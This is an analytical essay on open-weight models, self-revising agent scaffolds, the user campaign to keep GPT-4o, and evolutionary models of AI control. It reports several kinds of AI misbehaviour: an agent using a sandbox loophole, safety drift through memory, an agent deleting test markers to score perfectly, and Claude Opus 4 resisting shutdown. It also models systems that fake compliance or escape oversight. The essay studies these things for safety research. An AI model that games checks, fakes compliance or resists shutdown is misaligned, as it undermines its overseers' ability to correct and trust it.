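The main benefit and the main risk of publishing weights both arise because the provider can't change or withdraw the model afterwards. AISI lists this dependability among the benefits of open models. A hospital can test such a model, run it on its own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere, and know that an update won't alter its behaviour. Users attached to an old version can keep it. But criminals can rely on the model in the same way, and any power the developer had to take it away from them would also let the developer take it away from the hospital.

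Open weights also let outsiders examine a model in ways its developer might not allow. AISI uses them for some of its safety research. Nief and colleagues could test subliminal learning on Qwen and Llama, but not on OpenAI's closed models. But researchers who find a fault in an open model can't remove it from the copies already in use. A company can correct a fault in a closed model for all its users at once, if outsiders manage to find it and the company agrees to act.

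Competition lowers prices. At the developers' advertised rates, a long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Cheap models also make customers less dependent on a few American firms. Someone who runs Qwen can keep and alter it indefinitely, but few users could afford to train its replacement from scratch, so they still depend on Alibaba or another large developer for the next model to build on.

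A developer who is unsure about a model's dangers has good reason to wait, because it can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are published. The strongest objection is that waiting achieves little if another developer is about to release an equally capable model. This objection is convincing when several similar models are already available, but much weaker for the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because its release would give everyone that ability, including people whom later developers would have refused.

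## Agents that keep learning after release

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can be sure that the weights won't change, but the agent's behaviour still might. If the agent takes notes on its work and reads them before each new task, after a year it may act quite differently from when the hospital tested it, and the test results would then no longer describe its behaviour. If other agents read the same notes, a habit that one agent picked up can spread to agents that nobody has tested with it.

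*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) points out that methods for revising a scaffold, or harness, usually aim at better results on the current task. An agent can improve by that measure while getting worse at something it used to do reliably. The paper therefore evaluates how much earlier behaviour each update preserves.

### Where the lessons go

An agent can store what it learns in its memory, a library of skills, its instructions or its weights. Memory is the simplest. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), customer-service agents with frozen weights search a shared memory of past cases before completing a task, and save new lessons for "future agents".

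A skill is a procedure that an agent can reuse, written as code or as plain instructions. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes Voyager, an agent that writes skills as code and stores them separately in a permanent library, so new skills don't interfere with old ones.

Some agents revise their own instructions. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model looks for patterns in its failures and proposes small edits to its scaffold. The program adopts an edit only after testing whether it damages existing abilities. Lessons can also be trained into the weights, though this takes more computation. The SKILL0 method first has an agent build up skills in its scaffold, then trains them into the weights.

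| What changes | When it stays with one instance | When it reaches other instances | How it can enter the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and notes | The notes belong to a single session | Other instances read the same memory | Developers train on the notes, or on records of work that used them |
| Skills and tools | The library is private | The agent shares the library or publishes a skill | Training moves the skill into the weights |
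| Instructions | The edit lasts for one run | Later runs start from the edited version | Developers train on records of the agent's work |
| Weights | Only one running copy has the update | Others copy the updated weights | The next model starts from those weights |

The same system can allow several of these routes. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system in which local entries belong to a single session, while global entries, which require an explicit request, remain available to later sessions. The system saves old versions so people can undo changes, but its records of agents' work can also be used to train later models. A developer who deleted a bad entry would also have to find the records of work it had influenced, or the next model might learn the same habit from them.

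### An agent that revises itself during a game

In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that changes its memory, skills, instructions and subagents while it works. The project grew out of livestreams in which Google's Gemini models played Pokémon video games while people watched and improved the scaffold. In later runs, the model could build its own tools. Without being asked, it used a loophole in its restricted environment to build a general tool for pressing a sequence of buttons.

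Continual Harness does the same job without people. The agent starts with a picture of the screen, a text map of the visible area, a set of buttons and a generic prompt. At regular intervals, a separate call to the same model, the "Refiner", reads the recent record of play and looks for failures such as walking in circles. It then rewrites the prompt, adds or removes subagents, turns successful sequences into skills, repairs broken skills and updates the memory. These changes happen while the game continues, so the owner doesn't get the chance to test the changed agent that a break between tasks would provide.

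Gemini 3.1 Pro with Continual Harness reached all 31 milestones in Pokémon Emerald at a median cost of $130. With only the basic scaffold, it reached 98% of them for $215. The smallest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the basic scaffold and 13% or less with Continual Harness, so an agent that isn't good enough at revising itself can make itself worse.

Improvements also carried over between runs. On Pokémon Red, agents that started with the scaffold from an earlier successful run and kept refining it reached every milestone more efficiently than agents that started from nothing. The researchers chose which scaffold to pass on, so this was still breeding. In another experiment, small open-weight Gemma models played while the Refiner kept revising the scaffold. A stronger model corrected the weakest stretches of play, and the researchers trained the Gemma models on the corrections. This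 built lessons from play into the models' weights, and the models got further in the game as training continued.

Feng, Karten and colleagues (2026), in a later post also called *Continual Harness*, report a test on 25 puzzle games whose rules the agent had to discover. Saved skills produced 62% of the agent's actions, so an evaluator who tested the model without its skill library would miss the source of most of its behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that misleading evidence can enter the agent's picture of a game. To limit the damage, the agent rates each memory from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule it has confirmed repeatedly). *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness in ordinary agent memory, where an overly general lesson can persist and mislead later instances.

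### Drift away from safe behaviour

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from ordinary work. They had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, fix software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its strategies in the prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused only 54.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without reflecting on it. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, the refusal rate rose only to 66.9%.

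Drift through memory can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, the researchers checked an agent's safety every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs show that the agent granted an unreasonable refund after round 50, received a high rating, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings. A safety check at round 50 would have missed the problem. Each check used only ten questions, so the size of the collapse is uncertain, but the learned association is a believable cause.

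Shao and colleagues also gave leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hand-written memories of past cases. In more than 60% of the tests, the models repeated whatever had earned good ratings before, at the expense of the user or the business. One agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the memories, no model made this kind of mistake. Because the researchers wrote the memories to mislead, the 60% figure doesn't measure how often agents would acquire such memories on their own.

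When models trained their own weights on tasks they had made up, safety declined more gradually, but it declined even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score.

Reorganising an agent's work had a similar effect. A program searching for a better way to write code selected a routine of making three attempts and combining them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step tended to select more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine used a similar routine, so other lineages might acquire this side effect along with a real improvement.

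Agents were also bad at judging tools from strangers. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Even the most cautious of the six models refused only 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that rate to 69.0%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but agents now have many more tools from strangers to choose from.

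### When learning becomes selection

A single agent that learns a new habit has not undergone natural selection, any more than a person who picks up a bad habit at work. The same can be true even when the habit spreads. Suppose 1,000 instances of a customer-service agent read one shared memory, and one of them records that refunds bring high ratings. By the next day, all 1,000 may be offering refunds. The share of instances with the habit has risen from 0.1% to 100%, but none of them left more copies than any other. In the Price equation, the covariance is zero and the whole increase counts as change between parent and copy.

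Selection begins when some lessons get copied more than others because of what they contain. The agents in *Learning on the Job* report which of the lessons they retrieved were relevant. If a memory system used such reports to decide which lessons to show most often, the lessons agents rated relevant would spread at the expense of the rest. Selection would then be acting on the lessons. It would also act on the agents if their lessons affected how often they were copied, for example if a company copied the agent with the best customer ratings, memory included, to all its branches.

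The remedy depends on this distinction. If the refund habit came from one unlucky entry in a shared memory, the company can delete the entry. But if agents consistently favour lessons that bring high ratings, some instance will soon write a similar entry and that one will spread too, so the company will have to change what it rewards.

### OpenClaw's shared skills

A large public collection of such lessons formed around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs continuously on a user's own computer and became popular in early 2026. Plain text files set much of its behaviour. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) describes one called SOUL.md, which contains principles such as "have opinions". Other files contain skills, which anyone can publish on the site ClawHub. Skills are well suited to evolution because they are easy to copy exactly and to alter.

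*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) counted more than 5,700 skills on ClawHub early in the year. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, put the number at 33,399 in March and 65,175 in June, though the number of new skills per month peaked in March.

The most popular tenth of skills received 46.93% of all downloads, and *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) warns that rankings, stars and download counts can amplify both adoption and harm. But a download doesn't show that an agent ever used the skill. Xiong and Zhang checked whether seven features, including downloads, predicted which of the June skills were still listed on ClawHub in July. None of the associations held up among the older skills, and the one for downloads reversed direction. About 93% of the March listings were still there in June, so any selection on ClawHub has probably acted mainly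 through how often people and agents copy each skill, rather than through removal.

Agents choose some of their own skills. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets agents find and add more skills by themselves. *SkillNet* (2026) connects OpenClaw to another collection of skills, which the agent searches before an unfamiliar task. The agent downloads what it needs and turns successful work into new skills. If many agents worked this way, skills could undergo selection, varying, spreading and giving rise to new versions without a person choosing any of them. Users could still delete a skill or limit what their agent may install.

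Behaviour can spread through a skill without selection. OpenClaw agents join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by installing a skill. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that this skill instructs the agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's website every 30 minutes and follow the instructions in it. Whoever controls that file can change the behaviour of every agent that obeys it, without anyone installing anything new. As with the shared memory of refunds, a change could reach all the agents at once, but here one operator would make it.

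It is much less clear how often instructions pass from one agent to another. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that agents commonly post instructions for others, and that risky instructions are more likely to draw replies that enforce a norm. The study measured posts and replies, so it can't show whether any agent followed the instructions, and it recommends that future research use records of what agents did. To measure selection, researchers would need to know which agents installed a skill, whether they kept using it, and whether they passed on an altered version.

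People examine few of these skills closely. On ClawHub, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Among the skills that Xiong and Zhang could read, 85.06% contained text that suggested sensitive powers, such as running commands or using passwords. Many useful skills need such powers, so this doesn't make them malicious. But the three automated scanners that check the site disagreed on 38% of the skills they all covered. Xiong and Zhang also had two security specialists judge a sample from a pool of 276 skills. The best scanner flagged about 61% of those the specialists thought needed human review, and the worst about 22%.

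### How much faster is inherited learning?

Agents that share what they learn can pass on acquired traits, as the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought organisms did. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, compares how quickly a population adapts with and without this kind of inheritance.

In their model, each individual picks one of two actions. Chance determines which action works in a given generation, and individuals that pick the other one leave no offspring. If the first action works with probability p, a line grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. If a fraction f choose it instead, the line loses this much growth per generation, measured as the logarithm of its growth factor:

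p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that the first action works 60% of the time instead of 40%. Only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a line that already suits the new conditions. The other lines have a log growth rate about 0.081 lower, so the well-suited line grows about 8% faster per generation.

| Mechanism | How the unsuited line's behaviour changes | Generations until the population's loss falls to 1% of its initial value |
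|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It doesn't; the suited line gradually replaces it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation | 22 |
| Agent-directed | The agent first tries one variant, which closes up to half the gap, and then learns | 6.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the suited line starts out so rare. Removing the first 90% of the loss takes 125 generations, but bringing it down to 1% takes only 20 more. Inherited learning doesn't depend on a rare line spreading. It shrinks the gap by 10% each generation, leaving about a tenth of the original gap after 22 generations. Because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, it falls to about 1%. With agent-directed change, trying ten variants per generation instead of one shortens the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

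These figures depend on the chosen numbers. In this example, Lamarckian evolution is sure to be faster than Darwinian evolution in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. The model also assumes that learning moves behaviour in the right direction, but the refund-giving agent's learning did not.

Lo and Zhao also consider a mistaken test. They cite a Darwin Gödel Machine agent that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. In the model, an agent with a mistaken test approaches the wrong target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Its measured performance keeps improving throughout.

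In this model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because reproduction depends on what works in the environment, whatever the test rewards. But the correction is slow when the mistake is small. If the test rewards choosing the first action 55% of the time when 60% would be best, a line that chooses it 60% of the time grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, that line would take roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

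Selection outside the developers' control could therefore sometimes correct their mistakes, depending on what the real environment rewards. A company that loses money on unjustified refunds has a reason to fix its agent, but if flattery keeps customers coming back, the market will reward it just as the test did.

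## Users who resist the retirement of a model

A company that decides its assistant flatters people too much can retrain it, but customers may keep choosing the older version as long as the company offers it. Retiring that version removes the trait more thoroughly. A company that keeps its weights private controls this step of the replication loop, because no outsider can stop it from switching a model off. Users can still put pressure on the company by protesting in public or cancelling subscriptions. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o tried twice to keep that model available and succeeded once.

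### An update that users liked

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and changed its personality several times while people were using it. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that users' approval had influenced the update at two stages.

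The first was training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The second was the decision to release. In an A/B test, which gives a few users the new version while the rest keep the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

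OpenAI reversed the decision quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B tests look good.

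Under the Price equation, all of this would count as OpenAI's doing, because OpenAI did the training and the copying. The quick reversal also shows that OpenAI could have chosen otherwise. But it still had the old version, and users had spent only a few days with the new one. Attachment usually takes longer to form. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 12-week study of 25 users of the companion app Replika, whose relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually. A developer who removes a trait within a week will probably meet less resistance than one who waits a year.

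### Two attempts to retire GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it without notice at the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Protests spread on Reddit and X within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded within five days by restoring GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

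In September, after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had picked. This was a compromise between keeping GPT-4o and retiring it, but the switching affected the conversations in which attached users probably cared most about the model.

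On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered what people had missed. Clubic calculates that 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people. The share was higher among users who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

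This time OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures and separate protests by users in China, who reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others reportedly wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

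Some users could still reach a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software use a model. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's, and the newest remaining version dated from November 2024. Critics said it lacked the same conversational depth. OpenAI scheduled the original May 2024 version to close on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will leave the API altogether in January 2027. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the October closures also covered versions that customers had fine-tuned. A derivative of a closed model therefore disappears when the developer retires its parent, unlike a derivative of an open-weight model, which can outlast the original product.

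That difference may explain the campaign's latest demand. On 7 October a supporter known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). OpenAI would not have to keep running the model, and BlueBeba argues that a model obsolete enough to retire can't also be too valuable to release. But if the weights were public, anyone could make descendants of the model, and OpenAI could never remove a trait from all of them.

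OpenAI's announcement gave low usage as a reason for retiring GPT-4o and did not mention safety. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon. The post, later deleted, was a personal opinion and doesn't show why OpenAI retired the model.

### Who wanted to keep it?

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest. She collected all 1,482 English-language posts on X that used #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, and two researchers coded each one by hand. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named the model, and one wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

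Many people also objected to losing the choice. Of the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) made an argument about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai treats this as only suggestive because the group is small. The sample came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief or anger when they write for an audience.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to be accountable and 42% for access to the model. Only 976 posts called for long-term preservation or independent use, which includes publishing the weights.

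These percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a language model, coded the posts, and so far Wu has reported reliability checks only for the reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder. Both studies also examined people who had joined a campaign. Even if every account in Wu's sample belonged to a different GPT-4o user, the sample would include less than 1% of Clubic's figure of 800,000, so we can't tell what most of the model's remaining users thought.

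### Longer survival or more descendants

The protest in August kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months. That extension has a lasting selective effect only if later models inherit the trait that made people fond of GPT-4o.

GPT-4o may have influenced later models through its users' feedback, which OpenAI says "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI worked on the newer models' personality and their help with creative ideas, and it added more ways to customise ChatGPT, such as a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If 1% of 800 million users chose the friendly style, that would be 8 million people, ten times as many as were choosing GPT-4o just before its retirement. These settings can also outlast the models they were introduced with. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, but it can offer the same choice of styles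 with each new model.

OpenAI has not said whether it trained the newer models on GPT-4o's answers. If it did, they may have inherited some of GPT-4o's manner directly. If its engineers produced the warmth in some other way, GPT-4o has no descendants in the strict sense, but its users still made warmth more common. In the Price equation this would count as design, since OpenAI changed the trait between one model and the next, but OpenAI was responding to users' attachment to GPT-4o.

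It also matters whether OpenAI restored the warmth users liked without also restoring the emotional reliance that worried it. Wu notes that OpenAI, when discussing ChatGPT's safety, listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If reliance rose again along with warmth in the later models, the protest partly undid that improvement. OpenAI could show whether this happened by publishing results for GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the same tests of sycophancy and reliance.

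Users' complaints don't reliably show what they miss about a retired model. Many called the newer models cold or robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which assessed several generations of GPT models, disputes that the newer ones had lost empathy. If the paper is right, users missed some other quality, perhaps familiar phrasing or a readiness to agree with them. A company that tries to satisfy users without knowing what they miss could bring back a trait it had meant to remove.

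Ratings may have more influence than protests on what later models inherit. A protest has to attract attention and persuade executives, while a thumbs-up can affect training without anyone noticing. The April update shows how easily this can happen, even if no one is attached to the model.

### Anthropic's commitments to retired models

Anthropic has tried to make retirement less final. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as it exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses, but does not promise to act on them.

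The company gives four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers may want to study old ones. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, and when the testers left it no other option, it took what Anthropic calls "concerning" misaligned actions. Anthropic hopes that models will resist retirement less if it is less drastic.

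Later models may read about this in their training data and learn to plead for their lives. Anthropic's promise to keep weights avoids most of that problem because it applies to every released model, including those that don't object. Stored weights also don't copy themselves, so Anthropic still decides whether they produce a new generation.

Continued access is more selective. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and to developers who ask for it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers loved the model, which had also been the company's best-aligned model when released. Opus 3 had expressed a wish to share its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with staff reviewing and posting the essays. Here a lovable character did help a model survive. But Anthropic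 also approved of that character, so the case doesn't show what the company would do if users loved a model it considered unsafe.

Anthropic has not made the same arrangement a general rule, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Its *Model deprecations* lists eight models, including Opus 3, that it retired from its own API during 2026. It retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's name. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, and Anthropic says it hopes to make past models public again eventually. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the original promises excellent first steps but said practical access to old models was still missing. So far, the commitments have affected what happens to models after retirement much more than whether Anthropic retires them.

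### Personas that people pass on

Attachment might also help a chatbot's persona, the character it plays in conversation, to spread without anyone copying the model's weights. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a LessWrong post, describes people who came to believe that they had "awakened" an entity in ChatGPT. They posted its manifestos, often about spirals and consciousness, on Reddit. Many shared what Lopez calls seeds, prompts meant to bring out similar personas for other people, or spores, files that let someone recreate a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. Some posts were openly intended to get these ideas into the training data of future models.

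Lopez compares this to parasitism when the persona harms its user, for example by reinforcing false beliefs. She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise in April. Most seemed to start with GPT-4o, although they could continue on other models. She thinks an update in late March was the main cause, because the rise began before the sycophantic update. When she tried a few seed prompts on GPT-5, about half produced a persona of this kind.

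Lopez found these cases by reading through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand. This is a good way to discover a pattern, but it can't show how common the cases are because she was looking for striking examples. She also had few full transcripts to show who had suggested what. She cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries at the time, so most of the ChatGPT cases would have started with it even if it were no more prone to this than other models.

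Users' beliefs may explain much of their behaviour. In a comment on the post, one reader suggested that users who think the personas are sentient are simply trying to help them, out of misguided altruism. The reader compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Another reader replied that ideas can spread in the same way whether or not they are true. Lopez accepted that many users act from altruism or curiosity, but thought that the personas had also inflated these users' sense of importance. She still considered a harmful persona a parasite, even when the user meant well.

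The personas may not descend from one another at all. Lopez reports that people were upset to find that others had the same "insights", which they took for theft. But if the same themes arose separately, GPT-4o was probably giving many people similar answers, rather than people passing them to one another. The seeds are better evidence of descent because people do copy them, but nobody has shown that a version's content affects how widely it spreads.

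Suppose 1,000 people see a seed, 1% try it, it works for half of them, and one in ten of those posts a new seed. Each seed would then produce an average of half a new one, a reproduction number (R) of 0.5, and the line would die out unless models kept producing such personas unprompted. If three in ten posted a new seed, R would be 1.5. Researchers could estimate the real R by tracing the wording of seeds from post to post and testing different versions in fresh conversations. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict.

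Lopez noticed the activity declining in August 2025 and thinks the removal of GPT-4o probably caused it. That would make sense if the personas depended more on that one model than on copied prompts, although interest might have faded anyway. She also describes the campaign that restored GPT-4o as one that the model "inspired", and warns that future models will know the tactic works. The studies by Lai and Wu suggest that the model need not have inspired most of the protest, since people had their own reasons for wanting it back. But a model that makes people attached to it can benefit from their protests without planning to cause them.

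### When users have good reasons

Users' objections can still be legitimate. Some had spent months learning how to work with GPT-4o, and lost the benefit of that effort overnight. Others said it had helped them through anxiety or depression. They were paying for a service, and the company changed it without asking them. A developer that ignored all such complaints would have more control over its models' traits, but it would not necessarily choose better ones. Lai recommends that companies plan for a model's retirement, with archives, optional access to old versions, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Wu argues that a company should check whether a replacement works for the people who have to use it, as well as whether it scores better.

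The argument against giving users the final say is that a model can make its users want to keep it running. Someone who depends on an assistant can't easily judge whether the dependence is good for them. OpenAI also faces several wrongful-death lawsuits, and Clubic reports that in a number of these the person who died had talked at length with GPT-4o about plans for suicide. But dependence isn't always harmful, and a company that dismisses every attached user as deluded would learn nothing from the ones who are right.

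A company can often respect these users without spreading the trait. It could keep the old model available to people who already rely on it, close it to new users, and exclude the existing users' ratings and conversations from later training. The model would remain in use for a while but have few ways to influence its successors. This would still cost money, and it would not settle what to do when a user is in danger. OpenAI responded to that problem by switching models during sensitive conversations, but in Wu's sample, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to such interventions.

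## What imperfect control selects for

A company that excludes ratings from users attached to an old model when training later ones closes one route by which the old model's traits could spread. Other routes stay open, since those users can still post the model's answers where a later model may learn from them. Most attempts to control AI systems have similar gaps. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect control of AI reproduction will favour, above all, traits that help systems escape it. If they are right, every test and approval step gradually selects for systems that can get past it.

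### Resistance to antibiotics

They compare this to bacteria and pests evolving resistance to the chemicals people use against them. *Uncovering the mechanism of action of a historical antimicrobial* describes a 14-day experiment in which researchers doubled the dose each time a population kept growing. By the end, bacteria were growing in 2 to 256 times the dose of ordinary antibiotics that would normally stop them. Bald's eyesalve, a medieval remedy that seems to attack bacteria in several ways at once, was also imperfect but much harder to evolve resistance to. Bacteria exposed to it grew in at most twice the eyesalve dose that would normally stop them.

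Changing the dose doesn't reliably prevent resistance. *Recognition–decision–execution* points out that even doses too low to stop growth can favour resistant variants. *Quantitative logics for directed evolution of an asexual population* explains that a strong dose kills most competitors, so the few resistant survivors can establish themselves more easily.

Large populations also make escape more likely. Some engineered bacteria carry a "kill switch", a genetic circuit meant to kill them in the wrong conditions. If a single gene controls the switch, mutants without a working switch will almost certainly appear in a population big enough to treat a field, according to *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*. Similarly, if a single trick can defeat a check on AI, some instance is likely to get past the check when enough instances face it.

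An antibiotic doesn't spare bacteria that have stopped making the patient ill, so the bacteria that resist it are the ones that leave descendants. An AI developer is more like a dog breeder, who gets rid of some animals and breeds from others. A system can get copied by doing what the developer wants, and whether control selects for systems that escape it depends partly on how much doing so improves a system's chances of being copied.

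### Four responses to control

Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a companion to their paper on adaptation speeds, compares four types of AI system. In each cycle of training and release, people judge every system and make fewer copies of the ones they consider self-directed. The penalty, π, is the fraction of its copies that a system judged self-directed loses. The error rate, ε, is the chance that people misjudge a system that isn't trying to deceive them.

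| Type | What it does | Copies per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts all its resources into getting copied | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Helps people, which costs it a fraction c of its copies | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Seemingly compliant | Stays self-directed but pays c_D to pass the evaluation | 1 − c_D |
| Escaping | Pays c_E to get copied where people have no control | 1 − c_E |

The last column gives copies relative to the number an unrestricted self-directed system would leave, which is set to 1. The type that leaves the most copies per cycle eventually takes over. In Lo and Zhao's example, complying reduces a system's copies by 0.10, faking compliance by 0.15, and escaping by 0.20, and people misjudge 10% of systems.

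| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Seemingly compliant | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escaping | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Seemingly compliant |

A penalty of 0.1 is too weak, because a self-directed system loses less by accepting it than by helping people. At 0.3, compliant systems do best. A penalty of 0.9 nearly wipes out the openly self-directed systems, but it also falls on the 10% of compliant systems that people misjudge. Compliant systems then lose more from helping and being misjudged combined than systems that fake compliance lose from avoiding detection.

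The limits follow from comparing the types in pairs. Compliance beats self-direction when

(1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with π gives the lower limit:

π > c/(1 − 2ε + cε)

Compliance beats faking when (1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − c_D, and it beats escaping when the same holds with c_E. Only the cheaper of the two matters, which gives the upper limit:

π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c)/(ε(1 − c))

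With the numbers in the example, compliance wins when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556, but it wins slowly. At a penalty of 0.3, compliant systems leave only 2.7% more copies per cycle than fakers, so the ratio of compliant systems to fakers takes about 26 cycles to double.

### Accuracy before severity

In this model, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's claim is true only under some conditions. Selection favours real compliance over a wide range of penalties, even though people misjudge one system in ten. The claim would hold if the population contained no compliant systems, which is close to the situation of bacteria facing an antibiotic. Fakers would then beat self-directed systems at any penalty above about 0.17.

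Making the penalty harsher helps only up to a point, but reducing errors lowers the minimum penalty that works and raises the maximum. With the other assumptions unchanged and an error rate below about 5.6%, even a complete ban on systems judged self-directed would favour compliance. At 20%, only penalties between 0.16 and 0.28 work, and above 27% none do.

Lo and Zhao give the two kinds of mistake the same rate, but the upper limit depends only on how often people wrongly penalise compliant systems. If people missed 20% of self-directed systems but wrongly penalised only 5% of compliant ones, any penalty above about 0.13 would favour compliance. A developer should therefore confirm that failures are real before deleting every system that fails a check.

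Low error rates don't help if faking reduces a system's fitness less than real compliance does. Fakers pass the evaluation by definition, so the error rate doesn't apply to them. In the example, a reduction of 0.08 would be small enough for fakers to always leave more copies than compliant systems, even if people never misjudged an honest system. Perfect control would therefore have to be impossible to fool as well as free of ordinary mistakes.

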